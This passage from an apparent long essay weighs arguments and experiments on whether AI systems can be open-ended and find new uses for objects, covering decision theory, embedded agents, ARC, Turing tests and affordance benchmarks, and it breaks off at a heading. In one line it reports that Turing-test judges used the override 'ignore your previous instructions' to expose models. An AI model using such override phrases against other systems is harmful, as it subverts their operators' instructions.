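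Keeping the old ratios is sometimes unreasonable. Evidence that the ceiling might collapse could also suggest that the roof is in worse shape than the owner thought, which would make a failed repair more likely. The owner would then need a separate update for that information. The theory also gives no probability for the collapse itself, although the decision may depend on it. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory doesn't specify starting probabilities either. That is true, but the owner still has to estimate the probability of a collapse, which is the hardest part, without help from the theory.

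People can also expect to be surprised. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to someone who assigns a probability to discovering a consequence they can't yet imagine, and a utility to the consequence itself, though it may not exist. The owner could then set aside some money in case of trouble without knowing what the trouble would be. Neither version explains how anyone first thinks of a collapse.

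### An agent inside its world

According to the "big world hypothesis", the world is so much bigger than any agent that the agent should never expect to finish learning. For example, a courier who can't memorize every street in the country does better to learn the current city's streets and forget the last city's. Researchers have usually modeled this by limiting an agent's memory, computing power or energy. But someone has to choose these limits, and they make it harder to study what happens when an agent grows.

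*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the agent inside the environment. The paper's "universal-local environment" can run any algorithm, and the same local rule applies everywhere in it. Its example is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. Suitable patterns of these cells can carry out any computation.

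Lewandowski and colleagues model the agent as an "embedded automaton", a finite patch of the environment. Some of its cells receive input, some produce output, and the rest hold its internal state, which corresponds to a neural network's weights. At each step, the input and the internal state determine the output and the next internal state. The agent follows the same rule as the rest of the environment. They prove that, if the connections between cells meet one condition, such an automaton is equivalent to an ordinary learning agent that sees only part of its surroundings.

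An agent that occupies a finite patch of an infinite grid can store only a limited amount of information. Ten cells of memory have 1,024 possible states, so an agent with ten cells can't tell 1,025 different histories apart. Adding cells raises this limit but doesn't remove it. The agent may also need many steps of the world's time to complete one step of its own, so it can't follow everything that happens around it.

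To measure how well such an agent keeps adapting, the researchers define its "interactivity":

interactivity = K(future behavior) − K(future behavior | past behavior)

The first term is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's inputs and outputs over some future period. The second is the length of the shortest program that does so given the agent's past. If the future takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 300 given the past, the score is 700. An agent that repeats one action scores almost nothing because its future is simple, and so does an agent that flips coins, because its past doesn't help predict its future.

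Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the highest interactivity an agent can reach lies between αC and C, where C is its capacity and α is a fraction less than one. A larger agent can therefore do better, but no finite agent has all the capacity it could use. They also prove that an agent that stops learning falls short of the highest interactivity it could reach.

The formal measure has a loophole, however. An agent could store a random string of 1,000 bits and recite it repeatedly. Each recital takes about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but hardly any given the previous one, so the agent would score nearly 1,000 without adapting to anything. It wouldn't count as having stopped learning either, because the proof treats any change of internal state as learning, and the agent's state changes as it keeps track of its place in the string. Lewandowski and colleagues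 present the link between interactivity and adaptation as a speculative thesis, and this example suggests that the thesis needs some revision.

The version they use in practice is better in this respect. Nobody can compute K, so they measure prediction errors instead. They freeze one copy of a predictor, let another copy keep learning, and subtract the second copy's squared errors from the first's. To score well, the agent must behave in ways that the frozen copy can't predict but the learning copy can. Once a predictor had learned the recited string, further learning wouldn't reduce its errors, and the score would fall to zero.

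In their experiment, the agent's action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and it observed only its own previous action. The researchers compared two kinds of network for choosing actions. A deep linear network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. A ReLU network sets negative values to zero between layers, which lets it represent far more functions. The linear network scored higher. It learned to produce a slowly changing wave that a predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Its score rose a lot with extra layers and slightly with wider ones. The ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable pattern.

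This may reflect the training method more than the networks. The networks had at most four layers, but the method looked ten steps ahead, so it had to calculate the effect of each adjustment through the equivalent of up to 40 layers. The researchers acknowledge that the resulting instability could explain part of the difference. The experiment shows an agent generating its own changing problem and continuing to learn from it. But the agent never encountered anything it hadn't produced itself, and the researchers had fixed the 1,000 numbers it used to describe its world.

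### New to someone, and learnable by them

Interactivity rewards behavior that is hard to predict at first and easier to predict with experience. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, apply a similar idea to anything that produces a series of "artifacts", such as papers, designs or strategies. They call a system open-ended for a particular observer if its artifacts are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The two conditions are:

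- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

An observer who stops learning will always meet something more surprising later, and seeing more of the series always improves the observer's predictions.

One of their examples is a student who follows the papers of a rival laboratory. Suppose the student's error in predicting paper T after reading t papers is T − t. After three papers, the error is 2 for the fifth paper and 7 for the tenth, so the laboratory's work is novel. After nine papers, the error for the tenth is 1, so the work is also learnable. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition once the viewer has learned what static is like. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated random patterns, it may continue to surprise the viewer, but earlier patterns don't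 help to predict later ones.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was open-ended for experts because it kept finding strategies during training that surprised them and that they could study to improve. It would not be open-ended for an observer who already knew perfect play, or for an average player once its moves became too strange to learn from. It also depends on the observer's memory. A person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles will at some point forget what a derivative is and be unable to follow an article that uses one.

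Systems can also be open-ended for only a limited time. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent, trained on a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, and new abilities began to level off after about a month. Hughes and colleagues expect Clune's POET to stop producing anything new once its robots can cross every terrain it can generate. They also argue that a language model trained on a fixed collection of text isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that collection. They accept that retraining the model on new data or combining it with an outside test of its ideas could change this.

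AlphaGo shows that a search through a completely specified space can be open-ended for human observers, because the rules of Go generate every position and legal move. A system can therefore meet this definition of open-endedness without ever adding a new kind of option. The definition also requires the observer to choose the measure of error before seeing the system. A student may care about a paper's method and ignore its font, but somebody has to decide beforehand which features count. A paper that introduced a concept for which the student had no category would be hard to score.

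### Who sets the problem?

*Open Ended Intelligence* (Weinbaum and Veitas, 2015) objects to models such as AIXI that begin with an agent, an environment, a boundary between them and a goal. It argues that general intelligence "never starts with solving a problem" but begins earlier, as a problem takes shape. It also argues that a universal goal wouldn't help, because any action that served some of the goals it contained would harm others. The paper adds that the usual definition of intelligence leaves out environments containing other intelligent agents, a gap that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* later described mathematically.

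Weinbaum and Veitas take the central idea of their alternative from the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who used "individuation" to mean the process by which separate things come to exist. They give the example of two agents who meet without a common language. A strong hug might be a greeting or a threat, and its meaning develops along with the agents' relationship as they respond to each other. Similarly, evolution did not start with flight as a problem to solve, and people can recognize that problem only by looking at wings. Weinbaum and Veitas define "open-ended intelligence" as this process of forming agents, categories and goals.

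The criticism applies to the other theories too. Savage had no rule for choosing a small world, Karni and Vierø's theory starts after the discovery, and the researchers chose what Lewandowski's agent would maximize. But Weinbaum and Veitas offer no algorithm and no test for whether a system has open-ended intelligence, and they admit that nobody can ever speak of the concept clearly. They also don't show that computers can't carry out the process, and one of their own illustrations is a program that rewrites its code as it runs.

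The same difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Kauffman and Roli deny that uses form sets, but *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines affordances as a set. The definition starts with a list of states and a list of actions. An "intent" specifies the result an action should have, and an affordance is the set of state–action pairs that achieve the intent closely enough. A three-by-three grid with moves in four directions has 36 pairs. If the intent is to change position, 24 qualify, because the other 12 run into a wall. If the intent is to move left, only six qualify.

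Ignoring everything outside the affordance makes planning faster and lets an agent learn from less data. The cost is that the agent plans as if its intents always came true. If the intended and actual results differ by at most ε, then the value it loses is at most

2εγR / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the agent loses at most 1.8 out of a possible total of 10.

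This definition covers uses that nobody has thought of. If someone gives a robot the intent "the coconut is open", striking the coconut on the engine block belongs to the affordance, whether or not anyone knows it, as long as the robot's lists include the necessary states and movements. The robot then has to search for the pairs of states and movements that qualify. But Khetarpal and colleagues take the lists as given and assume that the intents come from a person, a planner or some other learning process, so their affordances can only narrow down an existing set of options.

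An algorithm can therefore revise its beliefs after a surprise and keep learning in a world too large for it to model. It is less clear where its new categories would come from. The rule of the Game of Life refers only to cells and their neighbors, but people watching the game noticed the glider, a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally across the grid. An agent inside the grid could predict a glider's path with much less memory if it had that category than if it tracked every cell. An agent that learns by reducing its prediction errors would therefore benefit from acquiring the category, even though its designer never mentioned gliders. None of the theorems shows that an agent of a given size would acquire it, or how long that would take.

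## What does each view predict about open-ended tasks?

No theorem settles whether a machine can form the new categories it needs, so the best way to compare the views is by their predictions. Some of these have been published, while others are only implied by what people have argued.

### A permanent ceiling

Roli and colleagues' argument that no algorithm can go beyond the categories it starts with implies that machines will never find a genuinely new use for an object. It also implies that they will hit a lasting ceiling on any task whose options nobody can specify. Jaeger lists seven abilities that make up general intelligence and says that only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be put in formal terms. He sees no realistic prospect of much progress soon on the other four, which are using common sense, setting and adjusting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity,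 and creating new representations of what one knows. He says that language models will never set their own goals, and he expects AGI, if anyone ever creates it, to come out of a biological laboratory.

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from a different premise, that nobody can build an adequate mathematical model of a complex system such as a human being. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they point out that a program that learns from data is guaranteed to do well only if future data come from the same distribution as its training data. They argue that human life never meets this condition because it is non-ergodic, which means roughly that the average over all possible histories can differ from what happens over time in any one of them.

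In an example borrowed from economics, a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5% a round. Nearly everyone who keeps playing eventually loses almost all their money, although the average keeps rising.

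The example is also a non-ergodic process that anyone can model in one line. Landgrebe and Smith rightly reply that real complex systems are not so simple. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that a program will fail, and people who learn from the past have no guarantee either. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that an earlier version of the argument shows only a practical impossibility with current mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith now say that a brain's behavior might be computable if anyone knew its equations and starting state, but that nobody can obtain these for some 10^26 interacting particles. That seems right, but nobody needs them to train a neural network. The dispute is over whether a network trained on less can be generally intelligent.

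They predict that machines tested on constantly renewed material will fail on "token sequences that are absent from their training material", where tokens are the words and word fragments a language model reads. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long message typed to a chatbot is a new sequence. The prediction has to be about new kinds of problem, and they would need to say which kinds count.

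### A lag that learning could close

The moderate open-world view predicts that systems will lag on open-ended tasks, however well they score elsewhere, until they can keep learning and set some of their own goals. Chollet's arguments support the learning requirement, and Bennett's standard of an artificial scientist with its own motives supports the requirement about goals. Benson-Tilsen's doubt that AI would soon invent interesting mathematical concepts is also consistent with this prediction.

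In the June 2024 podcast episode *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Chollet why a model that had seen everything would need to handle anything new. Chollet answered that no model can train on everything it will meet, because the world changes every day. Many insects get by on evolved behavior encoded in their genes. If the human environment had been predictable enough for that, he said, people would not have needed intelligence either.

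Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure speed of learning, and object that a standard based on performing tasks requires an ever-growing set of tests. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak made the well-known proposal to send a machine into a random kitchen and see whether it can make a cup of coffee. Chollet's standard would also take into account how many similar kitchens the machine had practiced in.

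### A lag that better scoring could close

On the search view, progress depends on computing power, the proposal distribution and the evaluator. Suppose a system gets a problem right on 1% of its attempts. If a proof checker can pick out a right answer, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success, and 1,000 make it almost certain. If the evaluator instead accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong, and more attempts won't change that proportion.

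The search view predicts that AI will solve open-ended tasks later than verifiable ones, as people or machines find ways to score them. It also predicts that a better evaluator will sometimes help when more computing power doesn't.

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues thought that training on ever-larger datasets was unlikely to produce open-endedness, partly because good text may run out. They expected it to come from combining language models with open-ended search, and said that the ingredients were already in place. A model trained on human writing has absorbed a good deal about what people find interesting, so it can both vary an idea and judge which variations are worth pursuing. If they are right, language models can supply part of the evaluator that open-ended tasks lack, though such an evaluator might still reject a correct idea that most experts dismiss, as many doctors dismissed Semmelweis's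 evidence for handwashing.

### Where the predictions differ

| Observation | Strong open-world view | Moderate open-world view | Search view | What would count against a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, proofs and code that a machine can check | Early success | Early success | Early success | **Shared**, so success can't decide. Lasting failure would hurt the search view. |
| Training on more text, with no other change | Ceiling remains | Lag remains | Not enough without search and scoring | **Shared**. Mastery of open-ended tasks this way would hurt both open-world views most. |
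| New uses for objects | None | Some, but fewer in unfamiliar situations | More with better proposals and tests | Strong: a working use with no precedent in the training data. Search: no gain from more attempts and better tests. |
| An open-ended task gets a reliable evaluator | Gains only on the part people can specify | Gains on that task, few on unfamiliar ones | Rapid gains | Search: no gain despite much more computing. |
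| A system becomes able to keep learning after training | Ceiling remains | Large gains on open-ended tasks | Gains if proposals or scoring improve | Moderate: systems that can't do this perform just as well. |
| Choosing which goals to pursue | Never, except by imitation | Needed for the most open-ended work | Possible if something can score the goals | Moderate: systems with only assigned goals match people at such work. |

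Jaeger expects algorithms to beat people at chess, Go, complicated scheduling and long mathematical proofs, so success at these tasks doesn't count against his view. All three views expect algorithms to lag on open-ended tasks, so a lag at any one date does little to decide between them. They disagree about what, if anything, would close the gap.

Doubts about scaling don't distinguish between the views. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI experts for a March 2025 report. According to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs better evaluators could give that answer, as could someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

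### Can people tell when they are talking to a machine?

One open-world prediction has already been tested directly. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that an AGI would have to hold an open conversation, that nobody can model human conversation mathematically, and that AGI is therefore impossible. People leave much of what they mean unsaid. For example, "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall" could come from tourists in France, or from truck drivers on their way from Paris, Texas, to Abbeville, Louisiana. Landgrebe and Smith thought that no dataset could cover all this variety, and that recorded words would leave out how the speakers had interpreted each other.

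Landgrebe and Smith concluded that machines "will not learn to speak as humans do", even with far more data than Google had used for its translation system. They expected most people who talked to one to quickly sense that something was wrong. That was easy to believe in 2019, when chatbots gave bland answers and lost track of conversations, and GPT-2 answered only 4.1% of the questions correctly on one test. The 2025 edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), kept the core argument.

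Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released results in 2025 that contradict the forecast, and later added a longer experiment. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The judges were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online.

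Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games when it was told to play an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36% without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, so they could usually spot a weak machine. The undergraduate judges could ask about campus lunch spots or the latest slang, but still chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student 69% of the time. In the longer experiment, which gave new judges 15 minutes, they picked GPT-5 in 59% of games.

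This refutes the forecast for short text conversations with ordinary judges. Jones and Bergen did not test conversations of an hour or more, or recruit expert judges, and either change might give a different result. Their most successful judges typed something strange or used a standard trick, such as telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Most judges made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

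*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a leading language model also passed a Turing test in Finnish, which counts against the idea that a small language and its culture would reveal the machine. But the study attributes the model's advantage partly to judges who underestimated what such a model could do, so better-informed judges might have done better. Jones and Bergen, however, found that judges who knew more about language models were no more accurate.

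Landgrebe and Smith have a partial defense, because they said in 2019 that passing the test as Turing described it was not a useful criterion for AGI. But they derived their forecast about conversation from the same argument they use against AGI. If a machine can converse convincingly without a complete model of human conversation, it may not need a complete model for other abilities either.

Landgrebe and Smith do not discuss these experiments in their 2026 essay. They criticize benchmarks instead, with some justification. For example, OpenAI examined 138 problems from a popular coding test that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some leading models could also reproduce the test's reference solutions, which suggests that they had seen them in training. That would inflate their scores, but correct answers to some of the flawed problems were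 marked wrong, which would lower them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad test doesn't show that an ability is absent.

### Chollet's forecast about his own test

Patel also asked Chollet whether the largest language model would score 80% on his ARC puzzles within a year. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Chollet said that average people scored about 85%, while the best system built on a language model had reached 35%. He was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% in a year, and said that if one did so by training on millions of similar puzzles, it would still be relying on memorization.

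Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% within the test's spending limit, and about 88% with roughly 170 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on some 300 of the public practice puzzles. Chollet called the result a breakthrough and accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had not seen before, but he said it was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

If o3 counts as a language model, it proved Chollet's doubt wrong in half the allotted time. But he thought o3 differed from earlier models by searching through possible chains of reasoning when given a new puzzle. He had told Patel in June that the missing ingredient was the ability to adapt during the test. The system that scored 35% adjusted its weights for each puzzle, and without that step such systems got only 1% or 2%. Patel replied that many believers in scaling expected this ingredient to be easy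 to add, and Chollet answered that it was "everything".

Both have a point. The high score did require something more than a larger model, as Chollet had said, but that addition was developed quickly. The search view would also predict the gain from extra computing. Chollet has since introduced harder versions of the test and favors combining deep learning with program synthesis, in which a system writes a new program for each task.

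### How each view can avoid being wrong

Jaeger describes the patterns that a model finds as "fully precoded in the data". If that means only that the data and the learning rule determine the result, it doesn't rule out any behavior. A critic who dismisses every success on that basis, or by calling it mimicry, is no longer predicting anything. Goldfeder and colleagues set aside the related claim that a system could pass every test and still only simulate intelligence, because no test could falsify it.

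To test the strong view fairly, experimenters need to use tasks devised after the model's training ended and search the training data for close precedents. They should also give the tasks to people with similar background knowledge. If a critic would credit one of those people with a discovery, the critic should also credit a machine that gives the same answer.

Supporters of search can explain away failures just as easily. They can say that nobody has found the right evaluator yet, or that the search needed more computing. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 operations for evolution is so large that they can keep asking for more. To make their view testable, they have to specify the task, the evaluator, the budget and the expected improvement beforehand. For example, they might predict that ten times as many attempts will raise a success rate from 20% to 40%. If the rate stays flat through several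 such increases, a lack of computing is no longer a good explanation. They also have to say who built the evaluator, because success is weaker evidence for their view if people must write a new one for every task.

The moderate view can also avoid refutation, by claiming that any system that succeeds must have been adapting and any that fails must not have been. Chollet limited this by telling Patel in advance that "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts to something truly new would change his mind. He didn't say how many cases that would take.

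## Can AI systems find new uses for ordinary objects?

If no algorithm can find a new use for an object, then when the usual tool is missing, a language model should only be able to recall substitutes that people have already written about. Since 2023, psychologists and AI researchers have run experiments that come close to testing this. In most of them, the researchers give a model a practical problem without the usual tool and see whether the model can solve it with something else.

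### Choosing a substitute

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, expected language models to know the familiar uses of objects but to struggle with unfamiliar ones. In one of their problems, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot works because one can trace its round bottom. The ruler doesn't help, although people associate rulers with compasses. In a comparison task, participants chose which of the same objects would "go best" with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

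The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. Each model answered every question six times, once for each order of the three options.

| | Which object goes with the usual tool? | Which object could replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
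| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

On the replacement task, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored far below the roughly 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that it kept picking the object associated with the missing tool. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation. But GPT-4 got three-quarters of the answers right, and the gap between its score and the children's was smaller than the gap between the children's and the adults'.

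Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, made that last point and ran a similar test with 20 newly written tasks, including one that could be solved by digging a hole with a table tennis racket. GPT-4o scored 85% when told to reason step by step, within a point of the average for 100 people. In a second experiment, adding more wrong options lowered the scores of both people and models. Showing the objects as pictures made little difference to people or GPT-4o but lowered the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

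These results count against the idea that language models can rely only on association. They don't show that a model would have thought of the racket if nobody had offered it. People find that harder too. According to *Imitation by combination*, children under seven are very good at copying someone who makes a tool but can't invent the tool on their own. Adults also rarely invent anything when the task is complex enough.

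### Thinking of the solution

*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 1,683 problems that require a complete solution. Each problem gives a goal, some objects and their limitations. In one, a wine bottle has to serve as a rolling pin. GPT-4 drafted the problems and then made each one harder, first by adding a detail that ruled out an earlier solution and then by adding irrelevant objects. Human checkers judged 377 impossible, so a solver also has to recognize when a problem has no solution.

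Human judges graded answers to a sample of 323 problems. An answer from a randomly chosen person was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for most of the models. Tian and colleagues also collected several answers to each problem from people and from GPT-4. Judged by the majority of these answers, people were right on 79.3% of the problems and GPT-4 on 73.3%.

People did better than GPT-4 largely because GPT-4 seldom identified impossible problems as impossible. The average person was slightly worse than GPT-4 at producing a workable solution, perhaps because people tend to see an object only in its usual role. People did better than GPT-4 on household problems but worse on gardening, farming and fishing. Knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered a lot for both.

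GPT-4 often suggested physically impossible actions, such as lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks. It did better when it had to check each step of its plan, or when it first considered what each object could do and then chose among the possibilities. The search view would predict both improvements, since checking the steps adds an evaluator and considering what each object could do gives GPT-4 more options to choose from.

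### Naming the part that does the job

A key can open a taped box because its hard, jagged edge can cut the tape. Someone who suggests the key but plans to use its round head hasn't solved the problem. *CreativityBench*, released by Qian, Ha and colleagues in May 2026, uses about 14,000 tasks to test for the difference between choosing a useful object and knowing which part of it to use.

To build the tasks, GPT-5.2 divided 3,816 household objects into 26,238 parts. It described each part's material, shape and condition, then listed what someone could do with it. This produced about 157,000 uses, some of them unusual, such as using a full vacuum-cleaner bag as a cushion. For each task, GPT-5.2 writes a story in which one of these uses is the best solution. The scene also includes 3 to 12 other objects, and a language model checks that nothing else there would work better.

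The models received a description of every part of every object and had to name the object and part to use. On average, ten models chose the right object 51% of the time, but got both the object and the part right only 19% of the time. Random guessing would get both right about 1% to 4% of the time. Even when a model chose correctly, a language model acting as judge rated its explanation of how to use the part only 3 out of 5 for correctness on average.

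Larger models were only slightly better. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, scored 18.8% with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), 24.8% with 14 billion and 25.9% with 32 billion. GPT-5.2 scored 18.2%, less than the smallest Qwen3 model. The models did worst on rare uses, as the moderate open-world view predicts.

People, however, scored below the models' averages. Ten people with science or engineering backgrounds tried 100 of the tasks and chose the right object 45.0% of the time and the right object and part 14.6% of the time. Qian and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the effort of keeping track of so many written details. Even so, the models' low scores are not evidence that they lack an ability people have.

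Some of the tasks may also have more than one good answer. A language model chose the stored answer over a model's wrong answer in more than 95% of comparisons, but it was also given an argument for the stored answer. People rated the stored answers 3.6 out of 5 for persuasiveness, 3.9 for creativity and 3.8 for feasibility. GPT-5.2 had generated the uses behind those answers, so it could evidently come up with unusual uses that people found workable, even though it was bad at identifying the one in the answer key.

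*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), by much the same group, introduced MM-CreativityBench, which replaces the written descriptions with pictures. A model is shown a scene and selects which objects and parts to inspect more closely. GPT-5.4 got both the object and the part right in 19.2% of 333 tasks, and the best model without special training got 24.0%. GPT-5.4 inspected fewer than two objects on average before answering. Inspecting more objects wasn't enough by itself, since a small Qwen model inspected five and also scored 19.2%.

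Training helped much more. The researchers trained an even smaller Qwen model on worked examples of how to inspect a scene, then trained it to prefer answers based on visible properties over answers that sounded plausible but were wrong. Its score rose from 15.6% to 41.7%, and it needed only a third as many steps. None of the scenes, objects or parts in the training tasks appeared in the test, so it couldn't have memorized the answers. But both sets of tasks came from the same catalogue of parts and uses. The model may have learned what kind of answer the catalogue tends to contain, and an open-world critic could say that the model's categories came from the catalogue.

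### Hiding the object's name

A model that reads the word "knife" can recall that knives cut, without considering why. *Affordance20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by hiding the object. The model sees eight possible uses and must choose the one that suits the object. It can first ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface.

People won 64.2% of these games, and guessing would win 12.5%. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won 45.9%, and GPT-5 won 35.5%. When Jiang and colleagues instead told the models the object's name in a sample of the games, the models scored between 54.6% and 75.6%. Recall therefore explains a good part of what models seem to know about the uses of objects.

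Recalling the usual uses of familiar objects doesn't fully explain the models' success. The researchers showed four models the transcripts of games they had won and asked them to name the hidden object, and each failed at least 90% of the time. They had usually found the use without identifying the object. In 30 other games, the researchers gave objects strange properties, such as a soft, flexible blade. The models did about as well as before and rarely chose the normal object's use.

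The language models' main weakness was choosing what to ask. After about five questions, the answers gave them almost no new information. A simple program won 51.2% of the games, more than any of the language models. It always asked the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most, but it also had a list of example objects for each use.

The researchers also gave the models written rules about which physical properties each use requires. Where the rules covered the right answer, accuracy rose by an average of 17.7 percentage points. Where they didn't, it fell by 25.0 points, because the models relied on the properties listed for the wrong answers. This supports the open-world criticism that a fixed set of categories can mislead a system about anything outside it. But the game has only 59 uses, all familiar, such as piercing and conducting heat, so it can test reasoning about known uses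 but not the discovery of new ones.

### When nobody mentions a tool

In ordinary life, people often have to notice for themselves that a tool would help. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability in AI models with 36 text versions of escape-room games, in which the player knows only that the aim is to get out. A player might have to realize that a wooden walking stick can pry open a lid. The game gives a hint after 50 actions without progress. GPT-4o needed an average of 10.3 hints and 724 actions per game, compared with 4.3 hints and 258 actions for people.

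The researchers then added two modules to the program that ran GPT-4o. One kept a list of unsolved problems and failed attempts. The other had the model suggest possible uses to try whenever it found a new object or problem. With these additions, GPT-4o needed 5.0 hints and 453 actions, which closed almost nine-tenths of the gap with people in hints and more than half in actions, with no change to the model. The result is good evidence for the search view, although the games accept only the solutions their designers programmed.

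*Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether models would build a tool when they didn't have to. In its game, a player must open 9 to 11 locked doors. Examining a door yields a shard of one of two to four types and a key to a random door, often a key the player already has. One pair of shard types combines to make a machine that can produce the key to any door. The player knows that objects can be combined, but not that the machine exists. Random letters replace the names of everything in the game, so a model can't rely on what it has read about keys or machines.

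With ten doors, collecting the keys by luck and using them takes about 39 actions on average, and the player has 47. Larger models generally won more often, but they didn't always build more machines, and Claude Opus 4.8 built fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models were good at collecting the right shards and using the machine once they had it, but were less likely to put the shards together.

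That wasn't always a mistake, because in some versions of the game it is quicker on average to keep examining doors. But the models often held the right pieces and didn't experiment with them. Even four types of shard make only six pairs, so a program that tried every pair would easily have found the useful one.

### How new are these uses?

One objection to these experiments is that someone has already listed the objects. The objection is a good one for the teapot test, because the experimenters had noticed that a teapot would work. It is weaker for *MacGyver*, whose problems list the objects but not what to do with them. Roli and colleagues' own robot had even fewer objects to choose from, since the room contained only the coconut and an engine block. But a real house contains thousands of objects, and the models' scores on CreativityBench fell as the number of objects increased.

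The stored answers are a bigger problem. If a model thought of a good use that wasn't in the answer key, CreativityBench would count it as wrong, so the test can't detect the kind of new use that open-world critics say AI systems can't find. Human judges can accept a solution that nobody expected, as they could in *MacGyver*, but they may also approve a plan that would fail if someone tried it.

It is also hard to tell whether a use is new to the model. People have long traced round objects, and some have surely written about it, so the solution to a newly written task can already be in a model's training data. Yiu and colleagues had a related problem in another experiment, in which models had to work out which blocks made a machine light up. Some models cited the team's own earlier articles as the source of their answers.

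None of these experiments shows a machine finding a use that has no precedent in its training data, so they don't refute the strictest form of the open-world claim. But the claim now has much less support. Early models chose by association, as the critics would expect, but later models mostly didn't. GPT-4o improved at escape games when it kept better track of what it had tried, and a small model more than doubled its score with training. The remaining weaknesses, such as looking at too few objects and asking poor questions, look like problems an algorithm could fix. The best systems of late 2026 are also newer than the models in these experiments and may do better.

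### What would a decisive experiment need?

The best test would use objects made after the model's training ended, so that nobody could have written about them in its training data. Engineers could make them, perhaps from a new material that stiffens when wet, and leave them in a room full of ordinary things. The experimenters would set a goal, such as getting a ring out of a narrow drain, without listing the objects or choosing a method in advance. Any solution that got the ring out would count, even if nobody had expected it.

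People would need to get the same number of attempts as the machine, and checking the training data for similar solutions would usually require the developer's help.

Gjerde and colleagues acknowledge that judging in words whether an object would work is different from using it. Testing a robot would be more realistic, but it might fail by dropping the ring even if its plan was good. The experimenters could separate planning from dexterity by having a person carry out the machine's instructions exactly, then repeating the test with a robot.

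The same experiment could help decide between the three views if it gave some systems extra attempts and a reliable report of each result, and let others keep learning from one problem to the next. If neither change helped and people still solved the problems, the strong view would have much better evidence than it has now. It would be very hard to maintain that no algorithm can improvise if the systems repeatedly found solutions that neither their developers nor the experimenters had thought of.

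## Does machine mathematics recombine known methods or create new ones?

A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its language. It gives a search for proofs an evaluator that almost never accepts a wrong answer, which a search for ceiling repairs lacks. If combinatorial search can produce new ideas anywhere, it should be able to do so in mathematics.

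Roli and colleagues hold that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. But one of them, Jaeger, expects machines to do well at long proofs. A machine proof of a famous conjecture therefore counts against the open-world view only if finding it took an idea that wasn't already in the literature.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

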